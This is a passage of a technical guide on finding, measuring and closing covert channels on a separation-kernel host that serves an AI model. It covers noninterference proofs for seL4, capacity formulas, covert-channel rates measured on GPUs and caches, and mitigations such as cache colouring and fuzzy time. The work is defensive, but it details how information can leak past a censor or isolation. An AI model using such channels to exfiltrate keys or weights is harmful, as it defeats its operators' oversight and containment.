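The disk queue is labeled L because a hostile program in the key partition could put the key into an ordinary reply and would not need the queue. That holds only while nothing examines the replies. If the operator adds a checking program, like the censor in Rushby's design, the disk queue becomes a way around it. The same applies to every attribute shared between the model and network partitions once the operator inspects or limits the model's answers. On a host with such checks, the analyst should treat the queue and these attributes as potential channels.

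### Noninterference

The matrix is complete only if the analyst thinks of every row. Noninterference instead defines the absence of any channel in terms of what the receiver can observe. Under Goguen and Meseguer's 1982 definition, one program does not interfere with another if removing all of the first program's actions would not change anything the second observes.

Gligor gives the definition in symbols, here adapted to the example host. Let w be any sequence of requests to the kernel that ends with a request from the network partition, N. Let N(w) be the answer to that last request, and let w/K be the same sequence without any requests from the key partition, K. Then K does not interfere with N if, for every such w,

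N(w) = N(w/K).

The invented kernel fails this test. Suppose that in w, the key partition takes the last free slot and the network partition then tries to create an object. N(w) is an error, but N(w/K) is a success because the slot is still free without the key partition's request.

There are too many possible sequences of requests to check one at a time, but Goguen and Meseguer's Unwinding Theorem of 1984 reduces the problem to single steps. Two states of the kernel are equivalent for N if N would get the same answers from either, now and after any further requests. K does not interfere with N exactly when every request from K leaves the kernel in a state equivalent, for N, to the one before. In practice, the analyst divides the kernel's variables into those visible to N and those in what Gligor calls N's "blind spot", then proves that requests from K never change the visible variables,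 that the answers N gets depend only on visible variables, and that variables in the blind spot never influence visible ones.

The result is a yes or a no, with no estimate of speed, so a channel that leaks one bit a year fails the test just as a fast one does. In 1993, Gligor thought the method better suited to isolated trusted programs than to kernels with many shared variables, partly because no tool could then handle a system of significant size.

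### The seL4 proof

Twenty years later, *seL4* (2013), by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, presented such a proof for a working kernel. The proof covers seL4's 8,830 lines of C code, and a computer checked every step. The team assumed that all software outside the kernel is hostile, works together, and knows the kernel's code and the full configuration.

The theorem compares two possible states of the machine that agree on the scheduler's private data and on everything a given partition is allowed to learn about, but may differ in everything else, including other partitions' secrets. After the same number of steps from each state, however many, the given partition's contents are still identical, so the secrets have had no effect on it. This guarantee covers what is in a partition but not the fact that it exists or how often it runs, because all partitions are allowed to know the schedule.

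The policy can permit flows from A to B and from B to C without permitting a direct flow from A to C. The example host has this arrangement, since the key partition sends to the model partition, which sends to the network. A theorem of this kind would rule out the object table channel between the key and network partitions, but it would not stop the model partition from passing on whatever the key partition had sent it.

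Murray and colleagues proved the theorem for a specification of the kernel, then extended it to the C code by refinement, which means showing that the code behaves only in ways the specification allows. Refinement does not normally preserve secrecy. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* gives the example of a random number function whose specification allows any integer as the result, so a version that always returns a secret value satisfies it. The seL4 team therefore had to remove from the specification every choice whose outcome a program could see. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months and exposed several places where the kernel based visible decisions on internal data, each a possible storage channel.

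The team made only two changes to the kernel's C code. It added a scheduler that gives each partition a fixed slice of time in a fixed order, so that no partition can affect which one runs next, and it made a minor edit to simplify the proof. The team dealt with the other channels it found by restricting how people may configure the system.

seL4's method of deleting objects surprised even people who had worked on the kernel for years. A program refers to an object through a capability, a token granting the right to use it, and seL4 deletes the object when the last capability to it is deleted. What happens when one partition deletes its capability therefore depends on whether another partition still holds one. The remedy is to keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary in a place no partition can reach, so that no partition can delete the last copy. The kernel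 also does not isolate one partition's device interrupts from another's, so the proof requires the system to switch off all interrupts except the timer's. Device drivers then have to keep checking whether their device has finished.

An analyst using a matrix could have found the deletion channel, but only by thinking to include "other capabilities to this object" as a row. The team could not complete the proof until they had dealt with the channel. This is the main advantage of a proof over a table, but it applies only to state that the formal model includes.

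Outside the C code, the theorem also assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the boot code and 450 lines of assembly code work correctly, that the machine has one processor, and that the initial configuration is set up properly. It also assumes that devices do not use direct memory access (DMA), which lets them read and write main memory without going through the processor.

Murray and colleagues leave out timing channels through shared caches and devices. They also leave open the same jitter channel as in INTEGRITY-178B, which seL4 has because interrupts must wait while the kernel handles a call. The example matrix omits this channel too, because its processor time row has an entry only under *End turn*. That row should also have an entry for any call that can keep the kernel busy past the end of a window. Such calls make the potential channel a real one despite the fixed windows.

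The theorem does not even cover all storage channels. Suppose someone adapts seL4 to a new chip with extra registers that the kernel neither reads nor clears when switching partitions. One partition could leave data there for the next, and the proof might still hold.

### Extending the proof to timing

Murray and colleagues argued in 2013 that nobody could fully prevent timing channels on ordinary hardware and that the best hope was to slow them down. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) was more optimistic. By then, Ge and colleagues had built time protection into an experimental version of seL4, dividing shared hardware state between partitions or resetting it at each switch. A proof that this works must account for timing that depends on the exact order in which the machine uses its memory, which chip makers deliberately leave unspecified.

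For each step the kernel takes, *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* defines a set of "touched addresses" containing every memory location the step might use. The researchers then reason about all possible sequences of reads and writes within that set, so they don't need to predict the order. If the set stays inside the running partition's memory, the step cannot disturb another partition's share of a divided cache. The kernel resets the parts of the processor that it cannot divide, then waits until a fixed time so that the length of the reset reveals nothing.

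The resulting theorem extends the secrecy already proved for the kernel's data to the modelled hardware state and the clock, provided that the kernel stays within its set of touched addresses and performs each switch correctly, and that the hardware meets a stated contract. The model covers a single processor core that runs one stream of instructions at a time. It excludes memory controllers, connections shared between cores, and physical effects such as temperature and power consumption.

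Nobody has yet proved that seL4 satisfies all of these conditions. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, September 2026) reported that the original plan had broken too many of seL4's existing proofs, with at least 685 breakages remaining after the team had repaired others. The new plan is to fix the set of permitted addresses in advance and prove that no reference in the kernel points outside it. That proof was still in progress for the kernel's specification. For the C code, Liang's 2025 thesis had demonstrated a method on a small part of the kernel and argued that it would scale to the rest.

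The planned result also covers only completely isolated partitions, so it would not apply to the example host, which has two permitted flows. Permitted flows create their own timing problems. Sison gives the example of a one-way flow through shared memory. When the receiver reads the memory, it can push some of the sender's data out of the cache. The sender's later access is then slower, which reveals what the receiver did, so information has passed from receiver to sender. The team has built one-way communication designed to prevent this but has not verified it.

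The hardware contract is a further obstacle. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the x86 and Arm processors the group tested had no instruction to reset much of their internal state, and that some of the features concerned could not be turned off. The open RISC-V platform Cheshire now has the necessary instructions, but a kernel proof still assumes that the chip carries them out as promised. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor leaks no more through timing than a written contract allows. Such a proof needs the detailed circuit design, which an operator buying commercial processors does not normally have.

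### What the model leaves out

The kernel's specification can be correct and still omit the hardware state that carries the signal, as with the uncleared registers. The other common failures involve devices and configuration.

A device with DMA can copy data between partitions without a kernel call, so the copy would not appear in any column of the matrix. The 2013 proof avoids this problem by banning DMA, but a model server could hardly operate without it, because its accelerators move hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Murray and colleagues suggested that an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, might eventually let them relax the ban. But an IOMMU would not prevent an accelerator's traffic from slowing down another partition's memory accesses, and the timing theorem excludes memory controllers, among other components.

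A proof applies to a particular version of the kernel with particular settings. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced in 2026 that the proof of confidentiality now covers 64-bit Arm processors. But seL4's multicore version remains unverified, and a model server needs many cores. Recent corrections also show that defects remain in areas the proofs do not cover. The seL4 (2026) release notes for version 16.0.0 describe a possible kernel crash in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm, and the 2013 proof had assumed that the kernel's cache operations were correct. The next release, 17.0.0, fixed problems in unverified configurations and in unproved parts of verified ones. The seL4 Foundation writes that Anthropic had reported a number of these problems.

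The accelerators on a model server combine all of these difficulties. They have their own memory, caches, queues and firmware, much of it undocumented, so an analyst cannot list the shared attributes or determine which operations change them. Compromised firmware could also act as a sender without using any of the kernel's operations, so the matrix needs a column for each device's own actions.

A cautious analyst can treat an undocumented accelerator as one large shared attribute that every program using it can both read and modify, then check which partitions have access to it. If only the model partition does, the accelerator's internal state cannot directly connect the key partition to the network. The memory controller and the connections to main memory still can, because all three partitions depend on them. Testing those parts can prove that a channel exists, but a failed attempt rules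 out only the technique tried. The written analysis should therefore list such components as unexamined, so that readers do not take a blank row in the matrix as evidence that there is no channel.

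## Estimate how many bits per second each channel carries

The search on the example host found several real channels from the key partition to the network partition. The next step is to estimate each channel's capacity, because a channel that leaks one bit a day calls for a different response than one that leaks a million bits a second. An analyst can calculate the capacity of a storage channel, such as the object table, from how long a few kernel calls take, but usually has to measure the capacity of a hardware timing channel by experiment.

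Gligor describes two ways to calculate a covert channel's rate. Millen's 1989 method gives the highest rate that any code could reach. Tsai and Gligor's informal 1988 formula gives the rate for an even mix of 0s and 1s. Both assume that only the sender and receiver are running, the channel has no noise, and the two programs spend no time synchronizing.

### Count the possible messages

If a 0 and a 1 each take 10 milliseconds to send, a channel carries 100 bits per second. The calculation is harder when the two take different times. Suppose a 0 takes 1 millisecond and a 1 takes 2, and let N(t) be the number of different messages that last exactly t milliseconds. Every such message begins either with a 0, which leaves t − 1 milliseconds for the rest, or with a 1, which leaves t − 2. So

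N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

The counts run 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, and the growth settles at a factor of about 1.618 per millisecond. Picking one message out of N conveys log₂ N bits, so the capacity is

C = lim log₂ N(t) / t, as t goes to infinity.

The capacity here is log₂ 1.618, or 0.694 bits per millisecond, which is 694 bits per second. The sender reaches this rate by using the faster symbol more often. An even mix of 0s and 1s would average 1.5 milliseconds per symbol and carry only 667 bits per second.

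In a real storage channel, the time to send a symbol also depends on the symbol before it. If the table is already full, for example, the sender has nothing to do to signal "full" again. Gligor therefore draws most channels as a graph with two states, 0 and 1, one for each value the sender last left behind. Four transitions connect them. Let T₀₁ be the time to go from state 0 to state 1, T₀₀ the time to send a symbol that leaves the channel in state 0, and so on. If N₀(t) counts the messages that start from state 0 and N₁(t) those that start from state 1, the same reasoning gives

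N₀(t) = N₀(t − T₀₀) + N₁(t − T₀₁)

N₁(t) = N₀(t − T₁₀) + N₁(t − T₁₁).

For long messages, both counts grow in proportion to xᵗ for some number x. Replacing N₀(t) with A₀xᵗ and N₁(t) with A₁xᵗ turns the pair into ordinary simultaneous equations, which have a solution other than zero only if

(1 − x^(−T₀₀)) (1 − x^(−T₁₁)) = x^(−(T₀₁ + T₁₀)).

The analyst solves this numerically and takes the largest x. Since N(t) grows like xᵗ, the limit is simply C = log₂ x.

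### The inode table channel

Secure Xenix had a channel similar to the object table on the example host. The system keeps a table of inodes, the records that describe files, and programs fail to open a file when the table is full. The sender leaves the table full to send a 1 and leaves room to send a 0. On the IBM PS/2 Model 80 that Gligor used, switching programs took 3 milliseconds, trying to open a file took 12 milliseconds whether or not it succeeded, and closing one took 0.2 milliseconds. Each symbol needs two switches, one to the receiver and one back.

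| Symbol | Table before | Table after | Steps besides the two switches | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Full | Failed open | 18.0 |
| 0 | Full | Has room | Close, open, close | 18.4 |
| 0 | Has room | Has room | Open, close | 18.2 |
| 1 | Has room | Full | Open, failed open | 30.0 |

The two transitions that change the state add up to 48.4 milliseconds, so the equation is

(1 − x^(−18)) (1 − x^(−18.2)) = x^(−48.4).

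Its largest solution is x = 1.03356. The base-2 logarithm is 0.04763 bits per millisecond, so the capacity is 47.63 bits per second.

The informal formula is

B = b / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs).

B is the estimated capacity and b the number of bits per symbol, which Gligor takes to be 1 in most practical cases. Ts is the average time the sender needs to set the variable, Tr the average time the receiver needs to read it and prepare for the next symbol, and Tcs the time for one switch between programs. The averages cover all four transitions with equal weight. For the inode table,

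Ts = (0 + 0.2 + 0 + 12) / 4 = 3.05 ms

Tr = (12 + 12.2 + 12.2 + 12) / 4 = 12.1 ms

B = 1 / (12.1 + 3.05 + 6) ms = 47.28 bits per second.

The denominator, 21.15 milliseconds, is the average of the times in the table. The two results differ by less than 1% because three of the four transitions take nearly the same time, so an optimized code could raise the rate only slightly.

### A wrong figure in the 1993 guide

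In Gligor's other example, the upgraded directory channel, the receiver tries to delete a directory and fails if the sender has put a file in it. On the same machine, a failed deletion took 3,020 milliseconds and a successful one took 180. With the switches and the other calls included, a transition takes 3,026 milliseconds if the directory stays occupied, 468 if it becomes empty, 446 if it stays empty and 3,056 if it becomes occupied. The average is 1,749 milliseconds, so the informal formula gives 0.572 bits per second.

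Gligor gives 0.512 for Millen's method, which is too low. The informal formula describes a rate that a sender could reach by mixing 0s and 1s evenly, and Millen's method gives the maximum over all codes, so its result cannot be lower. Gligor's equation for this channel and its root, x = 1.00051598, are correct, but 1,000 times the base-2 logarithm of that root is 0.744, so the error is in the last step. The natural logarithm would give 0.516, which is close enough to 0.512 to suggest that somebody used the wrong logarithm and then miscopied a digit.

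The corrected capacity is 30% above the informal estimate because a 0 takes less than half a second to send, while a 1 takes more than three seconds. The best code therefore sends a 0 about four times out of five. Each symbol then carries only 0.73 bits, but takes an average of 0.99 seconds instead of 1.75.

This agrees with Gligor's comparison. Gligor reports that the two methods differed by at most 20% on Secure Xenix when 0s and 1s took similar times, but that Millen's gives higher rates when the times are far apart. A gap like that can appear after a system's builders slow a channel by adding a delay to only one outcome, such as the error return. The three-second failed deletion looks like such a delay, though Gligor does not say so. An analyst who used the informal formula there would overestimate how much the delay slowed the channel.

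The mistake doesn't move the channel across any Orange Book threshold, since 0.512, 0.572 and 0.744 all lie between 0.1 and 1 bit per second. It still shows why an evaluator should redo the arithmetic. One quick test is to compare a stated maximum with the informal estimate for the same transitions, since a maximum lower than the estimate means there is an error.

### Choose what to time

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the times used to calculate it. On most Unix systems, between ten and forty kernel calls can change or reveal a given variable, and the analyst should use the fastest ones that would work in the channel. Gligor warns against timing calls in isolation. The Xenix call that changes a file's size runs faster when it enlarges the file, but it then doesn't change the number of free disk blocks, so a sender can't use it to signal through that number. Using the faster time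 would overstate the capacity and could lead the builders to add delays that needlessly slow legitimate programs.

Switching time is hard to measure because each switch changes the conditions for the next. Gligor recommends keeping only a few programs on the machine, repeating the measurement perhaps a hundred thousand times, and using the smallest value. The report must give the exact hardware and settings so that someone else can repeat the result.

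The assumption that b equals 1 may be too low. Suppose the example host's object table has 1,023 slots. The number of free slots then has 1,024 possible values, so a receiver that could learn the exact number would get 10 bits per turn instead of 1. If the network partition gets 100 turns a second under the kernel's fixed schedule, the upper estimate is 1,000 bits per second instead of 100. An analyst who keeps b at 1 should be able to explain why the receiver cannot learn more per turn.

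### Noise

Other activity on the machine makes the receiver misread some bits. If each bit has the same probability p of flipping, independently of the rest, one use of the channel carries

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) measures the uncertainty about whether a bit has flipped. The channel carries a full bit per use at p = 0 and nothing at p = 0.5, where the received bit is no better than a random guess. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) uses the same formula for channels in simulated memory and multiplies the result by the raw bits per second.

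In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) sent bits between programs on two graphics processors (GPUs) that shared the host computer's memory controller. At 50 raw bits per second, 0.5% of the bits were wrong. H(0.005) is 0.045, so the channel carried about 48 bits per second. At 100 raw bits per second, the error rate rose to about 9%. H(0.09) is 0.436, so the channel carried about 56 bits per second. Doubling the signalling speed therefore increased the information carried by less than a fifth.

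Noise can reverse the ranking of two channels. *NVBleed* (2025) tested NVLink connections between GPUs, with both ends of the channel inside one virtual machine. The raw rate was 70,590 bits per second on a Google Cloud machine, with a 4.78% error rate, and 60,710 on an NVIDIA DGX-1, with a 1.86% error rate. If both error rates count flipped bits, the Google machine's channel carried about 51,000 bits of information per second and the DGX-1's about 52,600.

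Evaluators leave noise out of the estimate. Gligor says noise from other programs can reduce a channel's bandwidth by up to about 75%, but the reduction depends on how many people use the machine and how busy it is, so nobody can guarantee it during an attack. *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) illustrates this dependence with an imaginary two-state machine in which any command from any user flips the state. The machine has a sender, a receiver and a bystander. If the receiver knows whether the bystander has issued an odd or an even number of commands, each reading of the state carries one bit about the sender. If odd and even are equally likely and the receiver doesn't know which it was, a reading carries no information about the sender. In between, the capacity is 1 − H(q) bits per reading, where q is the probability of an even number and H is the binary entropy function.

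So the same machine can have a capacity anywhere from zero to one bit per reading, depending entirely on what a third party does. Every case counts as a flow under noninterference, the definition behind the seL4 proof. Millen calls this definition pessimistic because it allows for an attacker who knows or controls what everyone else is doing. That pessimism seems right for the example host, because the only third party to a channel between the key and network partitions is the model partition, whose software the operator has already decided not to trust.

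Timing channels seldom give a reading that is plainly 0 or 1, so researchers measure them statistically. *fence.t.s* (2024) describes tests on an experimental version of seL4 in which a sender acts on one of several known secrets while the receiver records how long its own work takes. The researchers count how often each time occurred with each secret, then calculate the mutual information, which is the average number of bits that one timing reveals about the secret. Random variation alone can produce a small positive number, so they also simulate data with the same spread of times but no channel, and they count a result as a leak only if it exceeds that baseline.

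Mutual information is measured here in bits per reading, so the analyst multiplies it by the number of readings per second to get bits per second. On a separation kernel, the number of readings may be the number of turns that the schedule gives the receiver. At 2 bits per reading and 100 turns per second, the channel carries 200 bits per second. The capacity can be higher, because Millen defines it as the maximum over every possible mix of inputs, and a test that uses each secret equally often tries only one mix.

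### Channels used together

An attacker can use more than one channel. The object table, the low-space flag and the cache might all carry parts of the same message between the example host's key and network partitions. The Orange Book does not require a combined estimate, but Gligor advises making one. For channels that work in parallel, the simplest approximation is to add their capacities.

Gligor also sets the switching time to zero before adding the channels' bandwidths, because one switch can serve several channels. For the inode table, this removes 6 of the 21.15 milliseconds per bit and raises the informal estimate from 47 to 66 bits per second. Two such channels together would count as 132 bits per second instead of 95.

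Adding the channels' rates can overstate the total when the channels depend on the same data or resource. The low-space flag on the example host follows from the number of free slots, so a receiver that already knows the number learns nothing new from the flag. In the GH200 channel that Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured, a second set of hardware counters raised the rate from 8,500 to 15,500 bits per second, which is less than double because the two streams competed for the same driver. For a security estimate, the sum is the safer figure unless the analyst can show why the channels interfere.

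A GPU can have many parallel channels. In *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, Han and Talbot (2026) tested three generations of NVIDIA chips, each with many identical processing units. They ran a sender and a receiver on every unit and added up the results.

| Chip | Processing units | Total rate (bits per second) | Rate per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | 20 million | 250,000 |
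| A100 | 108 | 27 million | 250,000 |
| H100 | 132 | 44 million | 333,000 |

At every rate, fewer than 1% of the bits were wrong. Testing only one unit would have understated the H100's total by a factor of 132.

### Why an old estimate expires

The same table shows how new hardware changes an estimate. From the V100 to the A100, the total rate rose only because the number of units did. The H100 has more units still, and the channel in each is also faster. Han and Talbot also found a second, slower channel, whose rate per unit rose with both generations.

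By Millen's equation, a channel's capacity is a thousand times higher if every operation takes a thousandth of the time. The inode table channel would therefore carry 47,600 bits per second if the same software ran each step a thousand times faster than it did on the PS/2. Gligor lists the speed of the processor, memory and disk among the things an estimate depends on, along with the use of caches and the amount of memory. A machine that is short of memory spends time moving data to and from the disk, so adding memory could speed up a covert channel.

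A new chip may also contain channels that analysts of older chips had no reason to consider. The counters that Nazaraliyev and colleagues exploited help the GH200 move frequently used data from the main processor's memory to the GPU's. An estimate made for an earlier GPU system without those counters would omit this channel.

### Rates measured on current hardware

Existing covert channels mainly exploit caches and memory, according to *RogueRFM* (2025). *SMaCk* (2025) reports measurements for the instruction cache of an Intel Cascade Lake processor. *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* (2026) compares two channels through a last-level cache, the large cache in front of main memory. One works only if the cache compresses its contents, and it is 13 times as fast as the standard technique.

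*On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* (2026) reports a channel between two cores of the same processor that sends 5 bits in about 1,239 clock cycles, or about 16 million bits per second at 4 GHz. This rate depends on a separate signal that tells the receiver when to start and stop timing, which arrives by some other route, such as cache contention or an ordinary permitted message. Two partitions with no other path between them could not reach this rate.

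| Shared component | Setting | Raw bits per second | Errors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU processing units | Two processes on the same units of an H100 | 44,000,000 | Under 1% | Han and Talbot |
| Processor | Two cores, with a separate timing signal | About 16,000,000 at 4 GHz | 4.5% | *On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* |
| Last-level cache | Channel that depends on compression | 2,886,700 | 0.98% | *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* |
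| Last-level cache | Standard technique | 220,200 | 0.91% | *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* |
| Instruction cache | Intel Cascade Lake | 189,000 | 0.3% | *SMaCk* |
| NVLink | Two GPUs in one virtual machine, Google Cloud | 70,590 | 4.78% | *NVBleed* |
| GH200 counters | Separate GPU instances | 8,500 | 1.5% | Nazaraliyev and colleagues |
| GH200 driver | Separate GPU instances | 8,100 | 4% | Nazaraliyev and colleagues |
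| Host memory controller | Separate GPUs | 50 | 0.5% | Song and colleagues |

Every rate in the table exceeds the Orange Book's guideline of 1 bit per second. The slowest is 50 bits per second and the fastest is 44 million. All but one also exceed the book's upper threshold of 100 bits per second. At the fastest rate, even the example host's bulk weights could be transferred in about 25 hours.

Rates fall as the sender and receiver share less. The fastest channel needs two programs on the same processing units, under a service that lets several processes use one GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each tenant its own processing units, which should close that channel, and the highest rate in the table between two such instances is about 5,000 times lower. When each tenant has its own whole GPUs, the rate drops to tens of bits per second. None of these arrangements brought the rate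 below the guideline.

The figures are not good enough for finer comparisons. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 83 papers on attacks of this kind from 2014 to 2024, all earlier than the papers in the table. Of the 52 papers that could be judged on whether they compared their results fairly with earlier work, 35 did not, usually because they quoted raw numbers from different hardware or under a different threat model. Thirty papers did not test how their attack coped with noise. Researchers also define "error rate" differently. Some count only flipped bits, while others, including Nazaraliyev and colleagues, also count missing and extra ones. The formula 1 − H(p) strictly applies only to flipped bits, so it gives only a rough idea of what the GH200 channels carry.

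Channels also differ in how reliably they work from one run to the next. The GH200 driver channel looks almost as fast as the one that uses the counters, but it delivered its message in only about half of the runs. A worst-case analysis should still use the full rate, because an attacker whose first attempt fails can try again.

A measured rate also reflects the skill of whoever wrote the test programs. Song and colleagues found that the receiver limited their rate, because it could take only about 340 readings a second while the sender was active. That leaves 17 readings per bit at 20 bits per second and about 3 at 100, which is why errors increased. A faster receiver might do better on the same hardware. A published rate is therefore evidence that a channel can carry at least that much, whereas Millen's calculation gives an upper limit for a storage channel.

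None of the rates in the table come from a separation kernel. Such a kernel's fixed windows of processor time would slow any channel whose sender and receiver take turns on one core, because the receiver can observe the channel only once per turn. They would do much less to slow channels through components that several cores and devices use at the same time, and a model server has many cores and devices.

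The bottom row of the table matters most for the example host, because all three partitions depend on the memory controller even if only one can use the accelerators. Song and colleagues showed that a GPU and a program on the main processor can slow down each other's memory accesses, just as two GPUs can. They did not measure how many bits per second this could carry in either direction. An analyst would have to test that on the operator's own machine, with every core and accelerator that the attacker could use. Until then, an estimate below the 56 bits per second that the two GPUs achieved would be hard to defend.

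## Remove, slow or audit each channel, and test the result

Once each channel has an estimated rate, the builders can remove it, slow it, or record its use so that somebody notices. Gligor reads the Orange Book's guideline as an order of preference: remove channels faster than 0.1 bits per second wherever possible, slow the ones that must stay to 1 bit per second or less, audit any that still exceed 0.1, and ignore the rest. Removal is preferable in practice because a channel through a shared table disappears once the partitions stop sharing the table. A delay has to grow as the hardware gets faster, and an audit record helps only after some of the secret has leaked.

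### Remove the sharing

The surest way to deal with a channel is to stop sharing the resource that carries the signal. If each partition on the example host has its own fixed-size object table, the key partition can fill only its own table, and the low-space flag reflects only the caller's slots. Separate disk queues for the model and key partitions work the same way.

Fixed shares waste capacity, since one partition can run out of slots while another's stand empty. Gligor warns that dividing memory in advance can seriously degrade performance if some shares see little use, but dividing the names of Unix message queues and similar objects has very little effect. A model server's weights take up the same 500 GB all day, so the operator loses little by fixing the model partition's share of memory.

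Builders cannot split the connection to main memory like this, because all the processors in a machine use it. Gligor proposes dividing such hardware by time, so that programs run simultaneously only if they have the same classification. On a separation kernel, only one partition would run at a time, so the sender and receiver would never compete for the connection. If every waiting program has a different classification, all processors but one stand idle, so Gligor suggests letting administrators turn this mode on and off.

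### Slow the channels that remain

Delaying the error return suits channels that work by exhausting a resource, because requests rarely fail in normal use and the delay barely slows legitimate programs. But the delay has to be long. The inode table channel on Secure Xenix had a capacity of 47.6 bits per second. If every failed attempt to open a file took an extra second, the capacity by Millen's equation would still be 4.2 bits per second, because the sender can favour the symbol that causes no failure. Reducing it to 1 bit per second takes a delay of about 6.3 seconds. If all the other steps ran a thousand times faster, the same delay would leave 2.4 bits per second.

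Gligor therefore recommends delays that administrators can adjust to suit the hardware and to see how much each delay slows the system. The placement of a delay also matters. In one Unix example, programs can reach the same variable through five kernel calls, so a delay in one call doesn't slow the other four. A delay in the low-level functions behind the calls slows all five, but it has to be long enough for the fastest channel through those functions, and the slower channels get the same delay.

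Delays don't suit channels based on counters, because programs use the counters in normal operation and would slow down constantly. Many systems number new processes in sequence, for example, so a receiver that starts two processes can tell from their numbers whether another process started in between. Gligor puts the capacity of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems. If the kernel picks unused numbers at random instead, the capacity can fall to almost nothing with negligible overhead, provided there are enough numbers to choose from.

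Timing channels need a clock, so a kernel can limit them by making every clock available to a program imprecise. Hu developed a set of techniques for this, called fuzzy time, at Digital Equipment Corporation for the VAX security kernel, which ran separate virtual machines on one computer. According to course notes from UC Davis, the kernel generates clock ticks at random intervals, updates the system clock only after a tick, and rounds the time to the nearest tenth of a second before giving it to programs. It also holds back events such as arriving data until a tick, since a program could otherwise use them as a clock. Gligor reports a slowdown of 5 to 6% on the VAX.

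That overhead is modest, but fuzzy time can leave a usable channel. Trostle (1993), in *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System*, assumed ticks 20 milliseconds apart on average, as on the VAX kernel, and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second. At that rate, the example host's key would leak in about five seconds. The prediction depends on the model's assumptions. Gray (1993), in *On analyzing the bus-contention channel under fuzzy time*, studied a memory-bus channel that can exceed 1,000 bits per second, and pointed out that its capacity under fuzzy time varies with the assumptions about the environment.

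An operator can also add noise by running extra programs that alter the shared variable at random. These programs slow the rest of the machine too, and even Gligor's best case, a reduction of about 75%, only cuts 100 bits per second to 25. *The Last Mile* (Cock, Ge and colleagues, 2014) explains why noise is a weak treatment in general. Noise unrelated to the signal has to grow without limit as the target capacity approaches zero, so cutting a channel's capacity by much more than a factor of ten takes enough noise to severely degrade the whole system.

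They also showed how well a timing signal survives noise. Two packets took slightly different times to process on a server in Sydney running OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. An attacker in Oregon, 12,000 km away, could use a single response time to guess which packet the server had received, and would be right more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Holding back each response until a set time worked better than relying on noise, because it removed most of the difference at its source. It cut the success rate for an attacker on an adjacent machine from nearly 100% to 57% and increased processor load by 1.7%. OpenSSL's own fix left the success rate at 62% and increased load by 10%. The key partition on the example host could likewise return each decrypted block at a fixed time after the request.

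### Record the use of a channel

Auditing leaves the channel open and relies on detecting its use. The log has to show which program changed the shared variable and which one observed it. Gligor adds that programs must not be able to bypass the log, and that innocent activity must not look like a leak. Few channels meet all these conditions.

An auditor cannot learn from a log what the sender sent, because the sender can encrypt the message first. The auditor also cannot tell encrypted data from random noise, and Gligor says that only a constant stream of 0s or 1s is clearly noise. An operator who discovers a leak may be able to estimate how many bits leaked, but should assume they came from the most valuable secret the sender could reach.

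Often an auditor cannot tell from the log whether anyone used the channel. On the example host, the call that creates an object both takes a slot and reveals whether one was free, so the same entry could come from a sender, a receiver or a program that needed an object. An error is easier to interpret if it points to a single variable. A successful call does not identify the variable unless the log also records it, and the audit records of 1993 had no field for it. Hardware channels are harder still to audit. Reading memory is not a kernel call, so use of the cache channel would leave no entry.

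Gligor also considers noisy channels harder to audit correctly than noiseless ones, so random activity added to slow a channel may hide its use. Gligor values auditing mainly as a deterrent, but an outsider who planted code in a software library has less to fear from a log than an employee does. For the example host, the log is more useful as an alarm, because the network partition should almost never fail to create an object. A burst of failures would justify stopping the machine and replacing the key.

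### Time protection in seL4

The partitions on the example host need a cache, so the cache channel requires time protection. Ge and colleagues built this combination of dividing and resetting hardware state into seL4.

Cache colouring does the dividing. A cache consists of many small groups of lines, called sets, and the address of a piece of data determines which set can hold it. The kernel hands out memory in pages, typically of 4 KB. Pages that compete for the same sets have the same colour, and pages of different colours never compete. The number of colours is

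S / (w × P),

where S is the size of the cache, w the number of lines in each set and P the size of a page. The Exynos4412, a Samsung chip that Cock and colleagues tested, has a 1 MB cache with 16 lines per set, so it has 1,048,576 / (16 × 4,096) = 16 colours. If the key partition gets pages of eight colours and the network partition gets the other eight, neither can push the other's data out of this cache.

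The small first-level (L1) caches inside a processor core often have only one colour, so the kernel has to clear them. It must also clear the branch predictor, which records how programs have recently branched, and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which holds recent address translations.

The partitions would still share the kernel's code. Ge and colleagues gave two partitions separate colours, had the sender choose among kernel calls, and had the receiver count misses in the part of the cache those calls used. This channel carried 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits per second. Their solution gives each partition its own kernel. At start-up, the first program sorts free memory by colour, copies the kernel's code, stack and nearly all its data into each partition's memory, and then exits. With separate kernels, the channel fell to 0.0006 bits per reading.

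When a partition's turn ends, the kernel takes these steps:

1. It blocks the old partition's device interrupts, so that they cannot disturb the next partition.
2. It switches to the new partition's kernel and program, and admits the interrupts that belong to them.
3. It clears the L1 caches, the TLB and the branch predictor.
4. It reads the small amount of data that all the kernels still share, so that the time needed to reach it later does not depend on the old partition.
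5. It waits until a fixed time has passed since the timer interrupt, then lets the new partition run.

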